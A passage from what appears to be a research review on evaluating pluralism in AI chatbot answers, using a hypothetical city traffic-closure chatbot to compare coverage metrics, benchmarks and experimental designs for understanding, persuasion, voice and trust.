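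Unweighted coverage also depends on how researchers divide the views. If they split the exemptions camp into people who care about deliveries and people who care about disabled drivers, there are four views, and the one-sided reply's coverage falls from 0.33 to 0.25 although nobody has changed their mind. Its weighted coverage stays at 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same problem in systems that combine several models with equal weights, where splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence. Yang and colleagues avoid predefined categories by comparing a model's texts with individual human texts, but someone would still have to read the missed texts to find out which camp wrote them.

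### Sorting diversity by purpose or by behaviour

Two 2026 frameworks could help the city choose among these measures. One of them, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), sorts variation in models' outputs by purpose.

| Purpose | Usual view of variation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Bad | Invented or inconsistent facts |
| Usefulness to the user | Good | Repetitive ideas |
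| Fair representation of people | Good | Groups missing or stereotyped |
| Safety | Bad | Refusing a dangerous request in one wording but not another |

A single question can involve several purposes. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should be consistent about dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. The sampling chatbot may vary its position on closing the centre but should not vary its estimate of traffic on neighbouring roads unless the evidence is uncertain.

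Dhingra shows how improving one purpose can harm the other in each of the six pairs. For example, a medical model can avoid stereotypes by ignoring patients' age and race, but its diagnoses may get worse because both can be clinically relevant. Dhingra acknowledges that the paper identifies these conflicts without saying how to resolve them.

Wu and Bodhwani classify work by the model's behaviour and by the reference population, whose views define success. The behaviours are Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, and the reference population can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The same answer can score differently against a different reference population. For example, if the reference population is shopkeepers in the centre, and they split 20% for closure, 30% for exemptions and 50% against, the one-sided reply's weighted coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.2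 and the sampling chatbot's distance rises from 0 to 0.3.

Combining three behaviours with three kinds of population gives nine categories. Some of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria fit more than one category, so there are 38 entries in total: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only four for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries use a whole population, so none of the 29 papers tested whether an answer covers the range of views within a subgroup such as shopkeepers. Wu and Bodhwani suggest building a benchmark by asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible.

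The frameworks complement each other. In Dhingra's terms, the sampling chatbot has diversity between responses and the full chatbot has pluralism within one response. Both could serve fair representation, so the purpose alone doesn't decide between them. Wu and Bodhwani's categories clearly distinguish the two chatbots but don't determine which one the city should want. The city would have to choose a purpose first, then the behaviour and reference population that suit it.

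Even then, three of the aims would have no obvious place. Dhingra's accuracy purpose is about whether an answer is correct, not whether its reader understands the dispute. Neither framework has a category for whether people change their opinions for good reasons or whether groups decide well. Wu and Bodhwani do recommend studying how users interact with AI, because comparing answers with survey data can't show whether users manage to find other views.

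### What the text leaves unknown

A coverage score doesn't depend on who reads the text or what they do with it. Suppose 100 students study the full reply and another 100 skim it on their phones. The reply's coverage is 1 for both groups, but perhaps 70 students in the first group and only 20 in the second could state the case against closure in terms its supporters accept.

The scores in the table above also don't measure how a reply persuades people or how groups use it to make decisions. The full reply would get the same scores whether a voter came to support closure because of the evidence on air quality or because the reply listed that view first. The scores would also be the same whether a panel used the reply to ask its members about deliveries or read it and voted at once. Approval comes from readers, but it only measures whether they liked the reply.

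Exposure experiments suggest this gap matters in practice. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites a field experiment that replaced people's Twitter feeds with feeds from the opposing side. Engagement rose, but people did not report understanding the other side better.

Similarly, counting the different arguments in a discussion measures its range but not the quality of a decision. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. The main outcome was how many different arguments each participant mentioned. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the groups choosing a host city also shared more facts when they had an AI facilitator,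 but they did not choose correctly more often.

### Stated and measured aims

Many of the benchmarks and experiments measure an outcome that doesn't fully match the aim that motivates them. In the table, the stated aim is the purpose each project gives for its work.

| Case | What researchers count | Who judges | Stated aim | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Opinion groups that feel represented | People in each group | Voice and better public deliberation | Voice, as recognition only |
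| PluralEval, by Mundada and colleagues | Opinions from online discussions that appear in an answer | A language model | Showing users diverse views | Presence in the text |
| OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues | Match with survey answers | Survey data | Finding out whose opinions models reflect | Resemblance to a population |
| Modular Pluralism, by Feng and colleagues | Match with a group's most common answer | Survey data | Voice for neglected communities | Accuracy of steering |
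| Pluralistic Repair Score, by Vishwarupe and colleagues | Replies that keep disagreement visible under pressure | Trained raters | Keeping disagreement visible | Behaviour in a short conversation |
| PARETO, by Stray and colleagues | Approval from opposing sides | People on each side | Trust across sides | Approval after one reading |
| DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues | Opinion shifts that resemble those in deliberative polls | Participants' own survey answers | Legitimate persuasion | Similar direction of change |
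| Habermas Machine, by Tessler and colleagues | Endorsement and agreement | Group members | Collective decision-making | Acceptance of a text |
| Generative social choice, by Fish and colleagues | Ratings of the statement matched to each person | Survey participants | Voice | Voice, as recognition only |
| Hidden-profile task, by Córdova and colleagues | Groups that choose the best candidate | Researchers, who set the right answer | Collective decision-making | Accuracy on an artificial task |

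The cases closest to their stated aims are those where the affected people judge the result or researchers know the right answer. When the score comes from a language model or a survey, someone still has to show that it matters to people. The area chair who assessed PluralEval for a conference asked Mundada and colleagues for evidence that higher scores correlate with people's own perceptions of pluralism. Such evidence would strengthen the measure, though a reader can perceive an answer as pluralistic without learning much from it.

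Vishwarupe and colleagues set a useful example for publishing a score. They list what the Pluralistic Repair Score captures, what it omits, and which other test would fill each gap. For instance, they note that a model could score well while raising only a limited set of perspectives, so the score needs a coverage test alongside it.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for all such results. Researchers should state the intended behaviour, the reference population and how they sampled it, how they collected human judgments and model answers, and which metric tests the claim. A claim about readers or groups also needs a comparison group and a result that would count as failure.

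### A test for each aim

The next table applies these requirements to the city's chatbot. It includes trust across sides, the aim that Stray and colleagues added.

| Aim | Reference population | Task | Comparison group | Main outcome | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Members of all three camps | Read a reply, then write the best case for a camp they reject | Readers of an equally long one-sided reply | How far that camp accepts the case | No worthwhile gain, or worse judgment of the evidence |
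| Legitimate persuasion | Adult residents, including the undecided | Discuss closure with the chatbot, with either side's case first | People who discuss a neutral topic | Support a month later, after a strong counterargument | Support depends on which case came first, or the change doesn't survive the counterargument |
| Voice | Separate samples of each camp | Judge the passage on their own view and propose changes | People from the same camp who judge a passage by one of its members | Acceptance in the least satisfied camp, and proposals that change later replies | A camp clearly prefers its own member's passage, or no proposal has any effect |
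| Collective decision-making | Randomly selected panels | Estimate extra traffic and vote on a plan | Panels with equal time and no AI | Error of the estimate, and acceptance by the losing side | Neither improves, or one gets worse |
| Trust across sides | Members of all three camps | Use the chatbot for six months, with freedom to switch | People who start with a chatbot that favours their camp | Share of each camp still using it | One camp leaves far more often than the others |

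The voice test needs separate samples because a random sample of 60 residents would contain only about 12 who oppose closure. With 200 people from each camp, researchers could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of each camp that accepts a passage.

To measure understanding, researchers should first check how many residents pass Brand's ideological Turing test without reading anything, since a gain will be hard to detect if most already do. Participants could also have a chatbot write the opposing case for them, so researchers should disable copying and pasting, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to keep AI text out of the conversations in their persuasion experiments.

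The persuasion test has to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to a friendly machine. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* handled a similar problem with two control groups. One had an equally polite AI conversation about an apolitical topic, and the other played a game. The city could use the same two kinds of control group.

It could also test directly whether reasons caused the change. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument had an effect credibly different from the standard version's. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did instructing the AI to be brief, which cut the average conversation from 1,226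 words to 588. The influence of the city's chatbot would be hard to call legitimate if a version that gave no reasons moved residents as far as the ordinary one, or if the shift vanished once residents knew the chatbot's purpose.

Researchers should also decide before the test how small a benefit would count as failure, because a result may not be statistically significant simply because the sample was too small. Suppose the city considers a gain in understanding worthwhile only if it is at least 0.2 standard deviations, and tests 393 people per group. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.14 either side of the result. A measured gain of 0.05 would count as failure, because the top of its interval, 0.19, is below 0.2. A gain of 0.10 would be inconclusive, because its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, and the city would need to test more people to decide.
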